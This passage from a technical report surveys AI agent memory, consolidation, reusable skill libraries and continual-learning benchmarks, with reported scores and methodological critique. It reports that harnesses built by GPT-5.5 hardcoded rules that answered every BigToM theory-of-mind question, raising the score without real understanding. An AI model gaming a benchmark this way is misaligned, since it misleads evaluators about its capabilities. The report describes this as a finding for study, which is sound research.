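| Compares attempts, adds and deletes entries (Hippo) | 72.9% |

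Comparing attempts produced most of the gain, and adding and deleting entries added another 2.8 points. Repeated rewriting scored lower than no consolidation, and almost ten points lower than no memory. Each time the model rewrites an entry, it may drop a condition or blur a detail, and after enough rounds the entry may bear little relation to what happened. The term "consolidation" covers both the best and the worst methods in this table, so knowing that a product consolidates its memory is little help in judging how good that memory is.

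### Memory or just more tries

Hippo makes eight attempts at each task it learns from, so some of its advantage might come from trying more often, as Song and colleagues themselves note. On four WebArena sites, an agent with no memory succeeded in 64.3% of its attempts, but it solved 73.6% of the tasks at least once in eight attempts. They propose that anyone who claims an agent improves itself should first show that it beats plain retries on a similar budget.

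Hippo averages 71.8% per attempt on the same four sites. With its notes, an agent therefore achieves in one attempt most of the success that an agent without notes achieves in eight. This helps in practice because an agent that succeeds once in eight tries still has to identify the successful one, and some actions, such as sending an email, don't allow a second try. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the notes raised the cost of a task from $1.93 to $2.17.

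The gains were also about the same size for strong and weak models. On WebArena, Hippo added 8.7 points to the scores of both GPT-5.6 Sol, which started at 64.2%, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, which started at 33.8%. On SWE-bench Verified, it added 7.0 points for Sol and 8.1 for Haiku. At least over this range, these results go against the common expectation that better models will need notes less.

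Where the notes came from made a larger difference. Scores on WebArena tasks rose by 23.0 points on average when the retrieved notes came from tasks on which most attempts had succeeded. The gain was 13.0 points when most attempts had failed and only 3.3 points when all had failed. Notes from failed attempts show the agent what to avoid, but they may contain no example of what works.

### What Claude writes down

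Hippo's designers fixed the rules for what to save, whereas Anthropic's November 2026 article is mostly about what happens when the model decides. In one experiment, which 机器之心 describes in detail, Claude queried a database to answer a series of questions from CL-Bench, a benchmark of learning across tasks. After each attempt, it was given the correct answer and could write a note. Every question began in a new session, and only the folder of notes carried over.

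Successive Claude models used the folder differently. Sonnet 4.6 left untested guesses scattered across files. Opus 4.7 gathered its notes into one reference document and began to mark which facts it had checked. Sonnet 5 labelled answers as confirmed and wrote corrections after mistakes. Opus 5 was the first model to include in most of its entries a rule, the evidence for it, answers to earlier questions and warnings about traps it had met.

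Newer models do not always gain more from memory. PyTorchKR's *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026), a Korean summary of the article, gives the average scores. Memory raised Opus 5 from 0.564 to about 0.82, a gain of roughly 0.26. It raised the newer Opus 5.5 from 0.655 to 0.838 and Sonnet 5.5 from 0.644 to 0.833, gains of 0.18 and 0.19. The newest models score highest with memory, but they also do better without it, so less of their final score is due to the notes.

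Older models often didn't read their notes. Sonnet 4.6 opened its memory folder before answering less than half the time, while Sonnet 5 did so unprompted about nine times in ten. When Anthropic told Sonnet 4.6 to read the folder first and test its guesses about what had gone wrong, the model's score almost doubled. A test without such an instruction could therefore make memory look less useful than it is and badly underestimate what the agent can do.

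More detailed rules tended to make memory less useful. When Anthropic told Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 to record only their failures, both lost most of the benefit of memory. This fits Hippo's results for notes drawn entirely from failed attempts. Anthropic now gives its leading models only loose guidance, such as to save a note when a user asks or when something is clearly worth keeping, and leaves the rest to them.

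### Ten files against 413

Anthropic's *Pokémon Red* experiment shows the same change over a much longer task. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic compared two models' folders after about 10,000 steps of play. The older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had written 413 files in 225 folders, with a separate file for each battle, item and character it met, and had won one badge, the game's main marker of progress. Claude Fable 5 had nine files in two folders, plus a top-level file called global.md, and had won four badges. *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* (杨, 2026) gives the same figures, and Lorica counts ten files, presumably including the top-level one.

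Sonnet 3.7's records went out of date as the game went on, and the model spent more and more of its time managing them. Around step 10,000, it began its fourth "master" folder. Over the next 17 steps, it created six files, deleted nine, and made no move in the game.

Fable 5's notes contained plans, routes and rules that it had tested, and left out what the screen already showed, such as the player's money and position. After seven failed attempts to catch a Magikarp, one of the easiest creatures in the game to catch, it tried a different rhythm of button presses and succeeded at once. It wrote down that three or more failures in a row were a reason to change the timing. Its global.md file held the current goal, plans for coming battles and its own rules for using the memory. Opus 5.5 kept a similarly small set of notes and finished the game.

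The comparison changes the model and the notes together, so it can't show that the notes account for the three extra badges. Fable 5 is far more capable than Sonnet 3.7 and would probably have got further even without a folder. Giving Fable 5's notes to Sonnet 3.7, or the reverse, would separate the two effects. The folders do show that the number of stored files is a poor measure of how much an agent has learned, since in this pair the agent with more files made less progress.

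### Consolidation between sessions

Notes that a model takes during a task are written before it is clear what will matter later. Anthropic's dreaming step runs after the session, when the outcome is known. It launched as a product feature in May 2026 (SiliconANGLE, 2026) and can draw on the sessions of several agents at once. According to The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn*, a background job reads an existing memory and, if the developer wishes, up to 100 past sessions. It then builds a new memory without duplicates or outdated entries and leaves the original intact.

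Dreaming has two safeguards against the drift that may have ruined Hippo's rewriting variant. The job can check a note against the record of what happened, which is how it found the misplaced building in *Pokémon Red*. If the new memory is worse, the developer still has the old one. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* adds that the product logs every change, so a developer can trace a note to the agent and session it came from.

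Anthropic also used dreaming to build a wiki of linked pages from about 350,000 internal files, some 420 million tokens, from a software company it had bought. Opus 5 agents did the work over a series of sessions, each continuing from the one before. In each session, they explored files, wrote or corrected pages, merged duplicates and checked statements against the sources. Anthropic then scored answers to 25 questions about the files against a list of points that each answer should contain.

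With only the wiki to read, Claude covered 13% of the points after two sessions of dreaming and 48% after 128. It covered 53% by searching the original files alone, so even the finished wiki could not replace them. With both search and the wiki, coverage rose from 54% to 61% as the wiki grew, and Claude used about 20,000 fewer tokens per question.

The finished wiki raises the score eight points above search alone. That is a modest result on 25 questions, and Hatchery's agents, discussed in the previous section, did no better with consolidated memory than when they queried their full records. The kind of question probably explains much of the difference. In another of Anthropic's tests, Claude answered 24 questions about company mergers, more than half of which required facts from several documents. It scored 87% with the wiki and 73% with search alone. On a legal task where each fact was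 in a single file, the wiki gave no clear advantage. Consolidated memory seems to help when a question requires connecting facts from several documents, but less when the agent can search for a single sentence that contains the answer.

Consolidation can also leave an agent with more to read. Claude turned ten documents totalling 115 kilobytes into a 68-page wiki of 203 kilobytes. In a simulated company purchase, several agents wrote to one shared table of contract terms and overwrote each other's entries. A legal brief based on that wiki covered 41 of the 57 facts the graders were looking for. Anthropic had Claude study the failure and change its own instructions for building the wiki. The new instructions gave each contract its own page, with a single agent quoting the terms word for word, and the next brief covered more of the facts.

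All of this takes computation, as PyTorchKR points out. It happens when no user is waiting, and it counts as inference however many questions follow. If each of the 128 sessions processed 500,000 tokens, the total would be 64 million. If the wiki then saved 20,000 tokens per question, it would take 3,200 questions to save as many tokens as were used to build it. A company that consults the same files every day would reach that number quickly, but 25 questions would save only 500,000 tokens.

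Dreaming also selects what an agent reads at the start of every session. Claude Code loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its main memory file, which serves as an index to the rest. An entry in that part needs no retrieval, so in the notation of the first section its μ is effectively 1. A rule there can do the most good, or the most harm if it is false. Claude also follows long instruction files less reliably than short ones, which further limits how much the file can usefully hold. Much of the consolidation there involves moving details out and leaving links in their place.

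*The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) cites a survey of 435 papers on agents that run continuously. The survey found that researchers had paid more attention to collecting and retrieving information than to governing it, deleting it or recovering from errors. Hippo's experiment suggests that this is the wrong emphasis for an agent meant to run for months.

### Gains reported from products

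Companies that sell agent memory report larger improvements than most of the experiments do. On an internal test set of complex search tasks, Anthropic found a 39% gain over its baseline when it combined its memory tool with context editing. Context editing removes old search results and file contents from the window during a session to make room for new material, but it stores nothing for the next session, so the 39% doesn't measure what persistent memory adds by itself. The gain in percentage points also depends on the baseline score. A 39% improvement raises a score of 20% to 27.8% and a score of 50% to 69.5%.

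The blog post *Claude's 'Dreaming' Made Harvey's Agents 6x Better* claims a sixfold improvement at Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers. Other accounts describe it as a roughly sixfold rise in the share of tasks completed. If so, the agents must have completed less than 17% of those tasks before, because a completion rate can't exceed 100%. An agent that fails nearly all its tasks for one recurring reason, such as opening a file with the wrong program, could improve that much from a single note, much as the GitLab agent went from none of eight to all eight. Without the original rates, the number of tasks and a comparison with plain retries, the sixfold figure is an anecdote about one company's workflow and a poor guide to what memory adds elsewhere.

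## Skill libraries and passing experience between agents

A note can describe how to do a task, but the model still has to carry out every step each time. A skill stores some of those steps as a program. For example, once an agent has learned how to fill in a website's search form, it can save a short program that does this and run it whenever it needs to. The agent can also test a program before saving it, which is harder to do with advice. Because a skill is a file, other agents can use copies of it, including agents built on much smaller models.

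### From a solved task to a stored program

The best-known early example is *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), an agent that plays the video game Minecraft. Players gather raw materials and use them to make better tools, progressing from wood to stone, iron and diamond. Voyager ran on a frozen GPT-4 and added programs to its library in five steps.

1. GPT-4 proposes a task that suits the agent's surroundings and existing abilities, such as making a stone shovel.
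2. The harness searches the library for the five most relevant skills and puts them in the context window.
3. GPT-4 writes a program for the task. The instructions ask for general code that later programs can reuse.
4. The harness runs the program and returns any error messages and feedback from the game, for example that the agent needs two more planks. GPT-4 then revises the program. After four unsuccessful rounds, the agent moves on to another task.
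5. A second GPT-4 agent checks whether the task succeeded. If it did, the harness saves the program and indexes it by the vector of a short description, as in document search.

A later program can call a saved one by name, so the agent can build long procedures out of short ones.

Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the agents it was compared with. Much of that lead came from parts of the design other than the library. Choosing tasks at random reduced the number of items by 93%, and removing the check in step 5 reduced it by 73%. To test the library more directly, Wang and colleagues emptied the agent's inventory, moved it to a new world and gave it four unfamiliar tasks, with three attempts at each. They also gave the library to AutoGPT, another agent running on GPT-4. The table shows the average number of rounds each agent needed when it succeeded,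 with a limit of 50.

| Task | Voyager without library | Voyager with library | AutoGPT with Voyager's library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond pickaxe | 36 (2 of 3 succeeded) | 19 (3 of 3) | 39 (1 of 3) |
| Golden sword | 30 (3 of 3) | 18 (3 of 3) | 30 (1 of 3) |
| Lava bucket | 27 (3 of 3) | 21 (3 of 3) | none succeeded |
| Compass | 26 (3 of 3) | 18 (3 of 3) | 30 (2 of 3) |

Voyager succeeded in 11 of its 12 attempts without the library, so the library mainly saved time. AutoGPT failed all 12 attempts on its own and succeeded in four with Voyager's library. Writing the programs required a strong model. With GPT-4 writing the code, the agent found 5.7 times as many items as with the weaker GPT-3.5.

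### Routines for using websites

Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Workflow Memory*, applied the same idea to websites, but stored each routine as a description followed by example steps. After a task, a model judges whether the attempt succeeded. If it did, a model picks out a part likely to recur, such as searching for a product, and replaces details like "dry cat food" with a placeholder. Routines can build on each other here too. The agent first learned to find a place on a map by name, then used those steps as the first half of a routine for finding the place's postal code.

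On WebArena, the agent solved 35.5% of tasks with GPT-4. The best earlier agent without human-written routines solved 23.5%, or 15.0% when it read pages in the same format as this agent. A system with 14 routines written by experts solved 33.0%. On a subset in which every task came from a different template, the agent solved 33.2%, compared with 20.5% for the agent without routines. This suggests that it was not just learning the templates that many WebArena tasks share.

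This advantage disappeared with 2026 models, which did slightly worse with Agent Workflow Memory than with no memory in the tests by Song and colleagues described in the previous section. GPT-4 probably benefited from being shown how to search an online shop, but newer models can do this unaided.

The agent in *SkillWeaver* (Zheng, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) practises on a website before anyone gives it a task there. GPT-4o proposes a small exercise and attempts it. If a model judges the attempt successful, GPT-4o turns it into a Python function, which the harness tests. One such function, for a drug-information site, identifies a pill from its imprint, colour and shape. Its description logs earlier uses, including one in which several buttons matched "Search" and a more specific instruction fixed the problem.

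After 160 rounds of practice on each site, the functions raised GPT-4o's score on WebArena from 22.6% to 29.8%. On 57 tasks across four live websites, the average score rose from 40.2% to 56.2%. The score stayed at 11.1% on the car website, where the functions often brought the agent to the right page but couldn't do the visual reasoning that the last steps required.

Agents also misused functions that worked. When asked to save a hamburger recipe, one agent didn't recognise that it had a function for finding such recipes. Another picked the right function to look for chocolate chip cookies without nuts, but entered a search term that returned nothing.

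### Skills as ordinary files

Anthropic's Agent Skills format, published in October 2025, made skills easy to exchange. Each skill is a folder with an instruction file, SKILL.md, and any scripts, templates and reference documents. The model first sees only a short description of each skill and opens the full instructions when a skill looks relevant, so an agent can have many skills available without filling its context window.

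*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted 2,014,000 public skills, though the same skill may appear in more than one source. An earlier count, in January 2026, was about 37,000. The median skill, including all its files, is 7.2 kilobytes, or about 1,800 tokens.

In *Memento-Skills*, the agent maintains such folders itself. After a failure, a model reads the record of the attempt, identifies the skill most responsible and rewrites its instructions or code. If a skill's success rate falls too low, the system tries a different approach or writes a new skill. It then generates a test case and restores the old version if the new one fails the test.

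To measure the effect of this rewriting, the paper compares the full system with one that retrieves and runs skills but never improves them. On 65 held-out questions from GAIA, the full system scored 66.0% and the restricted one 52.3%. On 342 held-out questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the scores were 38.7% and 17.9%.

The GAIA result is weak evidence. The difference is about nine questions, and on the test the system did not use most of the skills it had improved in training, because GAIA's questions have little in common. The full system had also scored 65.1% on its first attempt at the training questions, almost the same as its final test score.

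Humanity's Last Exam divides its questions into subjects, and a skill refined on one biology question often helped with another. The agent scored 30.8% on its first attempt at the training questions. If those questions were as hard as the test questions, the gain over that score was about 8 points, well below the 21 points in the main comparison. The true effect may lie between the two, since the agent was already learning during its first pass.

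### Skills written by people and skills written by models

SkillsBench measures what skills add by running each agent on the same tasks with and without them. The current version has 87 tasks in eight fields, and programs check the results. The skills contain general expertise, and the benchmark's designers rejected any that gave away a task's answer. Across 18 combinations of model and harness, skills written by people raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points.

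For three agents, Li and colleagues also had the model write its own skills before attempting each task.

| Agent | Success without skills | Change with skills written by people | Change with the model's own skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0% | +18.2 points | −8.1 points |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 46.8% | +19.7 points | −11.3 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 36.0% | +24.8 points | −11.5 points |

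Some of the self-written skills were wrong but worded with confidence. In other cases, the agent never opened the skill, or writing it took effort away from the task. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, reports a smaller average loss of 1.3 points on an earlier version of the benchmark.

Both results leave open whether models can build useful libraries. As *SkillGenBench* (2026) points out, the model wrote each skill after seeing the task and used it immediately. It had no chance to practise first or to reuse a procedure tested in earlier work. Voyager and SkillWeaver, by contrast, saved a program only after it had succeeded.

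*Skill∞* (October 2026) describes a system that starts with a generic skill and improves it automatically. On SkillsBench, the success rate was 60.7% with its skills, 56.4% with skills written by people, 45.5% with no skills and 42.9% with skills the model wrote for itself. Models can therefore match human authors when the harness lets them revise their drafts, although this probably requires many trial runs.

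The gain of 16.6 points from human-written skills probably overstates what skills add to ordinary work. Li and colleagues dropped candidate tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and each agent had only a handful of relevant skills to choose from. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) made the choice harder in stages. The agents were first told to load the right skills, then had to decide for themselves, then had to choose among distracting alternatives, and finally had to search a collection of 34,000 skills. Performance fell substantially over these stages. This matters less to someone with a single purpose, who can find the right file and tell the agent to use it.

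Skills added an average of 28.8 points in natural science and 18.9 in cybersecurity, but only 11.6 in software engineering and 9.7 in mathematics, where models already know most of the standard methods. Short and medium-length instructions added about 20 points, but comprehensive documentation added 0.7. On 13 of the 87 tasks, skills lowered the success rate, often because they prescribed an elaborate method where a simple one would have worked.

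### Giving a weaker model a stronger model's skills

If writing a good skill takes more ability than following one, a weak model should gain most from skills written by a stronger model. *Exploring the Pre-Conditions for Memory-Learning Agents* (Shah, Veerendranath et al., 2025) tested this with Agent Workflow Memory. Llama and DeepSeek-R1, two openly available models, gained very little from skills they wrote themselves. With skills written by a stronger GPT model, their success rates rose by 64–87%. These increases are relative, so an agent that had solved 10% of its tasks would now solve 16–19%.

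In SkillWeaver, giving GPT-4o-mini functions written by GPT-4o closed a little over a third of the gap between the two models on WebArena. GPT-4o-mini solved 9.2% of tasks without the functions and 14.1% with them. GPT-4o solved 22.6% without any functions.

In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (August 2026) found much larger gains by transferring whole harnesses. They gave a "builder" model 195 sample questions with answers and had it write software around a weaker "target" model, GPT-5.4-mini. The software could rephrase questions, break them into steps, check the format of answers or solve parts of the problem in code. The builder tested its software on the samples, typically about five times, and the researchers then ran the final version on about 3,900 questions. All the questions tested theory of mind, here the ability to work out what the characters in a story know, believe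 or want.

| Who built the harness | Average score of GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|
| No harness | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini itself | 68.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 at low effort | 71.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 at extra-high effort | 85.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% |
| People | 93.9% |

The larger GPT-5.4 scored 61.9% with no harness, so giving GPT-5.4-mini a good harness helped more than replacing it with the bigger model. However, GPT-5.4-mini gained 19.3 points from a harness it built itself, half of what it gained from the one GPT-5.5 built. That half can't be strong-to-weak transfer, because GPT-5.4-mini needed only the sample questions and time to experiment.

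The harnesses improved scores mainly by giving the model less to do. More than half of them contained code that solved some questions outright. On BigToM, one of the four question sets, the answer usually depends on whether a character saw something change. GPT-5.5 used this pattern to write rules that answered every question correctly. Such rules raise the system's BigToM score, but they wouldn't help it understand a colleague's motives in an email.

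Gemini 3.5 Flash, a stronger target, had less room to improve. Its average score rose from 76.1% to 87.1%, and almost all of the improvement came from BigToM. The harnesses slightly lowered its scores on the two sets where it had started highest, from 82% to 77% and from 98% to 96%.

### A bank of experience that several agents share

Skills can also pass between agents of similar strength. *EpiCon* (Zeng, Hua and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which agents contribute lessons about images and documents to a common bank. One small model turns attempts into lessons, and another groups the lessons into a tree, summarises them and picks out what a new question needs. The models that answer the questions stay frozen. The two small models have 2 billion parameters each, and training them took about 31,500 examples. If each example had 5,000 tokens, training took about 6 × (2 × 10⁹) × (1.6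 × 10⁸) ≈ 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, which is tiny compared with any compute threshold.

Zeng and colleagues built a bank of lessons from 1,000 questions, using the model Qwen3.8-27B in the Codex harness, and froze it. They then tested other systems that could read the bank on 11 benchmarks, with one attempt per question. Gemma4-31B gained 3.2 points on average in the same harness, and Qwen gained 4.2 points in a different harness. In both tests, about 60% of the total improvement came from two benchmarks, one about documents and one about mathematics with pictures. A few other scores didn't change or fell slightly.

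The bank also helped GPT-5.6 Luna, a stronger model than the one that built it, raising Luna's scores by 1.7 to 6.0 points on the four benchmarks tested. Useful experience can therefore also pass from a weaker model to a stronger one.

In another test, a second harness used the bank and added lessons from another 1,000 questions. The original system then scored 2.1 or 3.2 points higher, depending on which of the two harnesses had started the bank. The gain might come from having two different contributors or from having twice as many questions, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. One document-parsing score fell from 63.4% to 58.9% after the harness that was weaker at that task had contributed, so a shared bank can also spread poor advice.

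Raw experience contains private details and duplicates, which is a practical problem when agents share it. *XferAgent* (2026) removes the original task, the final answer and the full record of actions before a lesson enters the shared store, then merges the lesson with similar ones. It also records which earlier lessons the agent had read when it produced the new one. Such a record could show where a borrowed ability came from if everyone who copied the lessons kept the record too.

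### Borrowing across a threshold

Suppose a developer trains a 30-billion-parameter model with 10²⁴ FLOPs, a tenth of the European threshold. A model trained with 10²⁶ FLOPs works out a difficult laboratory analysis and saves the method as a skill of 1,800 tokens. The smaller model can read that skill for about 2 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × 1,800 ≈ 10¹⁴ FLOPs, one ten-billionth of its training compute. The larger model also used only inference to produce the skill, so neither model's training compute changes. Rules for firms that modify another company's model may not apply to a firm that only adds skills, because adding a skill involves no training.

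A model below a threshold can therefore use procedures that a model above it worked out. In measured results, this usually makes the smaller model better at particular tasks but not equal to the larger one. The larger model can read the same file and may benefit more. On SkillsBench, the small model MiniMax M2.7 scored 34.9% with human-written skills, slightly above the 32.7% that the stronger GLM 5.1 scored without them. But GLM 5.1 scored 58.4% with skills, so the gap between the two models was 23.5 points when both had skills, up from 14.6 when neither did.

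This suggests that training compute still helps regulators identify the most capable models. It is less reassuring if the concern is whether a small model can carry out one specific dangerous task, because averages hide very large changes. On a SkillsBench task about detecting network intrusions, human-written skills raised the average success rate from zero to 81.5%. That task is defensive, and none of these experiments measured a dangerous capability, but they give no reason to think that harmful procedures would be harder to write down. Developers can train a large model to refuse to write such a procedure, but a human expert could still write it, and developers can't withdraw a copy that someone has already saved.

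The experiments also show the limits of borrowed skills. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the weakest model on SkillsBench, gained only 4.1 points from skills that added about 20 for many others, so a model needs some ability of its own to follow instructions. Skills helped little when new tasks had nothing in common with old ones, as on GAIA, or when the hard part was visual judgement, as on the car website. A skill can transfer only a method that some model or person has already found, so a small model has no method to copy for a task that nobody has solved.

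## How much lasting capability memory adds

In the experiments described so far, the effect of memory ranges from a loss of about ten points to a rise from no successes to eight out of eight. Some of that spread is real, because the agents and tasks differ. The rest comes from how researchers measured the effect, because a score after a long period of note-taking means little unless we know what the same agent would have scored without notes.

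### Why a rising score does not prove learning

A change in an agent's score over time doesn't by itself show how much its memory helped. If an agent solves 40% of its first fifty tasks and 60% of its last fifty, its notes may have helped, but the later tasks may also have been easier, or the agent may have had more attempts at them. Memento, for example, improved from round to round even without stored cases. An agent's score can also stay flat while it learns, if its tasks get harder.

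The problem affects even large and careful benchmarks. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) contains 120 chains of five work assignments, written by professionals such as engineers and accountants. An agent must pass each assignment to unlock the next. The best of 17 agents, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 47.67% of the 600 assignments when it could resubmit once after feedback. It finished 28 of the 120 chains.

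That agent passed 86% of the first assignments, 66% of the second assignments it reached, 69% of the third, 85% of the fourth and 70% of the fifth. These figures don't show whether it learned. The later assignments have longer checklists, which lowers the pass rate, but the agent reaches them only in the chains that suit it, which raises the rate. Because the agents kept their memory from one chain to the next and none ran with its memory wiped, the benchmark measures how well agents do long jobs but not how much memory contributes.

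A reset baseline removes most of this ambiguity. The researcher runs the same agent twice on the same tasks in the same order, once with its memory kept and once with it wiped before every task. Task difficulty is the same in both runs, so the difference in scores is the effect of the memory plus some chance variation, which repeated runs can reduce.

### A stream of returning puzzles

*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison of this kind. It adapts ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which a hidden rule turns one grid of coloured squares into another, for instance by filling every closed shape with blue. The puzzles need no specialist knowledge, so an agent can't do well just by recalling facts from its training.

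The stream consists of 25 rules and 200 grids, eight for each rule. About four rules are active at a time. Each stays active for about three grids, is inactive for about thirty, and then returns with a new grid. Saved answers to old grids don't help with the new one, but an agent that saved the rule can solve it at once.

Feedback costs the agent something. On each grid it can request up to eight demonstrations, which are solved examples of the rule, and it can submit up to eight wrong answers. Each demonstration or wrong answer costs one unit. A grid that the agent never solves costs the full budget of 16 units, so failing is never cheaper than asking for help. If the charge is c, the percentage of the budget used is

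u = 100 × c / 16.

An agent that solves a grid after three demonstrations and one wrong answer has used 25%. U is the average of u over all the grids.

Let U₀ be the average for the same agent with its memory wiped before each grid. An agent with perfect memory would spend as much as the reset agent the first time it met a rule, and nothing on later grids with that rule. Call its average U*. The most that any memory could save is then Λ, and L is the share of it that the agent did save:

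Λ = U₀ − U*

L = (U₀ − U) / Λ

Suppose the reset agent uses 20% of the budget on every grid. An agent with perfect memory uses 20% on the first of a rule's eight grids and nothing on the other seven, which averages 2.5%, so Λ is 20 − 2.5 = 17.5. An agent that keeps its memory and averages 13% has L = (20 − 13) / 17.5 = 0.4. An agent that learns nothing has an L of 0, and one that uses more than 20% because its notes are misleading has a negative L.

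L covers the period in which the agent is still learning. Lenton and colleagues then froze the agent, memory included, and gave it two tests of 100 grids each. The seen test has four new grids for each of the 25 rules from the stream. The unseen test has 100 rules that the agent has never met. On both, the saving is a share of everything the reset agent spent:

S = (U₀ − U) / U₀

Saved solutions lower an agent's spending only on the test it has already seen, while getting better at puzzles in general lowers it on the unseen test too.

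### What the harnesses remembered

Lenton and colleagues ran two fairly small models, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.3 Flash, in the ready-made harness prime-agent. For comparison, they built two much simpler memories. The first saves every demonstration the agent has paid for and shows it again for free. The second also has the model write a Python program for each rule, checks the program against the demonstrations and runs it when the rule comes up again. The table gives the savings, S, on the two tests.

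| What the agent keeps | Qwen, seen rules | Qwen, unseen rules | GLM, seen rules | GLM, unseen rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes, harness as shipped | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Notes, with expert guidance | 0.03 | about 0 | 0.74 | 0.07 |
| Saved demonstrations | 0.37 | −0.01 | 0.44 | −0.02 |
| Saved programs | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| Trained weights | 0.57 | 0.29 | not run | not run |

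With the harness as shipped, Qwen saved nothing. GLM's 0.12 is within the range of chance, but its average of 0.25 over three runs is outside that range. Both models would have done better with a plain list of old demonstrations.

GLM wrote useful notes, recording a rule in words for every puzzle. But the harness displayed only six entries per grid and selected them before the next puzzle was known. The model received the right rule on 40 of 154 returns. In the first section's notation, the rule was in M_t, but μ was usually zero.

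The harnesses failed in different ways with GPT-6 Luna, a model from OpenAI. Prime-agent carried a note into later sessions only if the model marked it as global, which Luna never did. Hermes-agent loaded its stored skills every time, but they contained only general advice. Openclaw never moved anything into its long-term memory.

Telling the agents to save liberally after every answer raised Luna's saving on seen rules to 0.42 in prime-agent and had no clear effect in the other two harnesses. The expert guidance, which was much more specific, told the agent to write a program for each rule, check it against the demonstrations, save it and reuse it. With that guidance, GLM's saving was 0.74 and Luna's was between 0.62 and 0.72 in all three harnesses.

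The harnesses could therefore store what mattered, but the models didn't identify it. The 0.74 came from memory designed by a person who understood the problem. Even with that design, GLM's saving on unseen rules was 0.07, with an interval that includes zero.

The results for harnesses as shipped warrant some caution. Lenton and colleagues report that prime-agent's Python skills failed to load in their runs. They also work for a company that builds agent systems, though none of the three harnesses is its own. Most of their runs used relatively small models on the easiest of the three ARC editions, which they list as a weakness.

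### What training the weights added

Qwen's trained weights are the only entry in the table with a clear saving on unseen rules. Lenton and colleagues trained Qwen between grids to imitate what GLM would have done in the situations Qwen had reached. Only GLM had access to the expert guidance during this training. The saving was 0.57 on seen rules and 0.29 on unseen ones.

Lenton and colleagues also tested a stronger teacher by having GLM teach through notes. GLM played the whole stream with the expert guidance, solved 98% of the grids and left its programs and notes for Qwen. Qwen then saved 0.34 on seen rules if it had the guidance too, and nothing measurable on unseen ones. The failure is notable because the puzzle generator's training rules are all built from a common set of 160 simple operations, which an agent could in principle have saved and combined in new ways.

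Training taught Qwen, in part, how to use the harness. Before training, Qwen solved 18 of the 100 unseen puzzles in the prime-agent harness and 31 in a bare loop with no tools, so the harness lowered its score. With the guidance in its context window, it solved 22 to 33. After training, it solved 47 to 52, more than in any of the untrained runs, so it had also learned something about the puzzles. Training on the games of two users, with 50 rules between them, raised the saving on unseen rules to 0.40, and using four users' games did not raise it further.

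### Databases, radio scans and office work

Grid puzzles are unusual work, and an agent might learn more readily in a setting that resembles its training. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested this in six fields, including software, sales forecasting and disease outbreaks. Anthropic took its database questions from this benchmark, CL-Bench for short. Each task is a series of problems that share a hidden pattern. In the database task, some prices are in whole cents and others in dollars, and a migration halfway through renames the tables, which makes some of the agent's earlier notes wrong.

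Asawa and colleagues ran every system with and without its history. They divided the difference by the room for improvement:

gain = (r_history − r_reset) / (r_max − r_reset)

If the maximum score is 1, a system that averages 0.40 without history and 0.55 with it has a gain of 25%. The highest measured gain was 25.4%, for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It used the simplest possible memory, keeping the entire record of the series in its context window. When the same model kept a notepad instead, its gain was 18.2%. ACE, the system of small edited entries described earlier, gained 8.6% with GPT-5.4 and cost the most to run.

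Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full record beats specialised memory systems, but their figures support this less strongly than this suggests. With GPT-5.4, the memory product Mem0 gained 20.2% and the full record gained 20.1%, both with wide margins of error. The full record also works only while it fits in the context window, and the learning lasts only for the session unless the harness saves the record. Gains varied greatly between fields. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 gained 65.1% in sales forecasting, but even the top system learned almost nothing in poker or in comparing medical studies.

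*EvoHarnessBench* (Ke, Patil and colleagues, 2026) changed the harness itself, giving agents more tools, skills or helper agents in stages. On simulated office work, GPT-5 with the full set of tools completed 30.2% of tasks without memory and 38.6% with the best memory system, which roughly doubled the tokens used. On a second set of tasks, from the benchmark Agents' Last Exam, the agent completed 12.2% without memory and 10.1% with the same system.

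As their harness grew, the agents also became worse at tasks they could already do, even though their weights stayed the same and everything they needed was still available. Ke and colleagues report average drops of 12.1% for added tools, 13.8% for added skills and 46.4% for added helper agents, though the project page from Salesforce Research puts the largest drop at 34.7%. An agent that collects skills for months could have the same problem, because it has more and more options to choose from.

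### Finding an answer sooner

Memory might make an agent faster without making its final work any better. Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, separated the two effects by giving five agents short series of machine-learning problems, with 30 minutes for each. One copy of each agent kept its session and files from problem to problem, and another started afresh every time. Qin and colleagues scored the final solution and also calculated a search score,

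(1/B) ∫₀ᴮ R(t) dt,

where B is the time allowed and R(t) is the quality of the best solution found by time t. If two agents both reach a quality of 0.8, one after 6 minutes and the other after 15, their search scores are 0.64 and 0.40. The first agent is 24 points ahead on search although their final results are identical.

Access to their history improved all five agents' search by 3.0 to 21.3 points. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced clearly better final solutions, by 7.6 points, while the other four agents' scores changed by less than one point in either direction. Most of the advantage came from reaching a first working solution sooner or from that solution being better. After Qin and colleagues adjusted for both, no agent had any advantage left.

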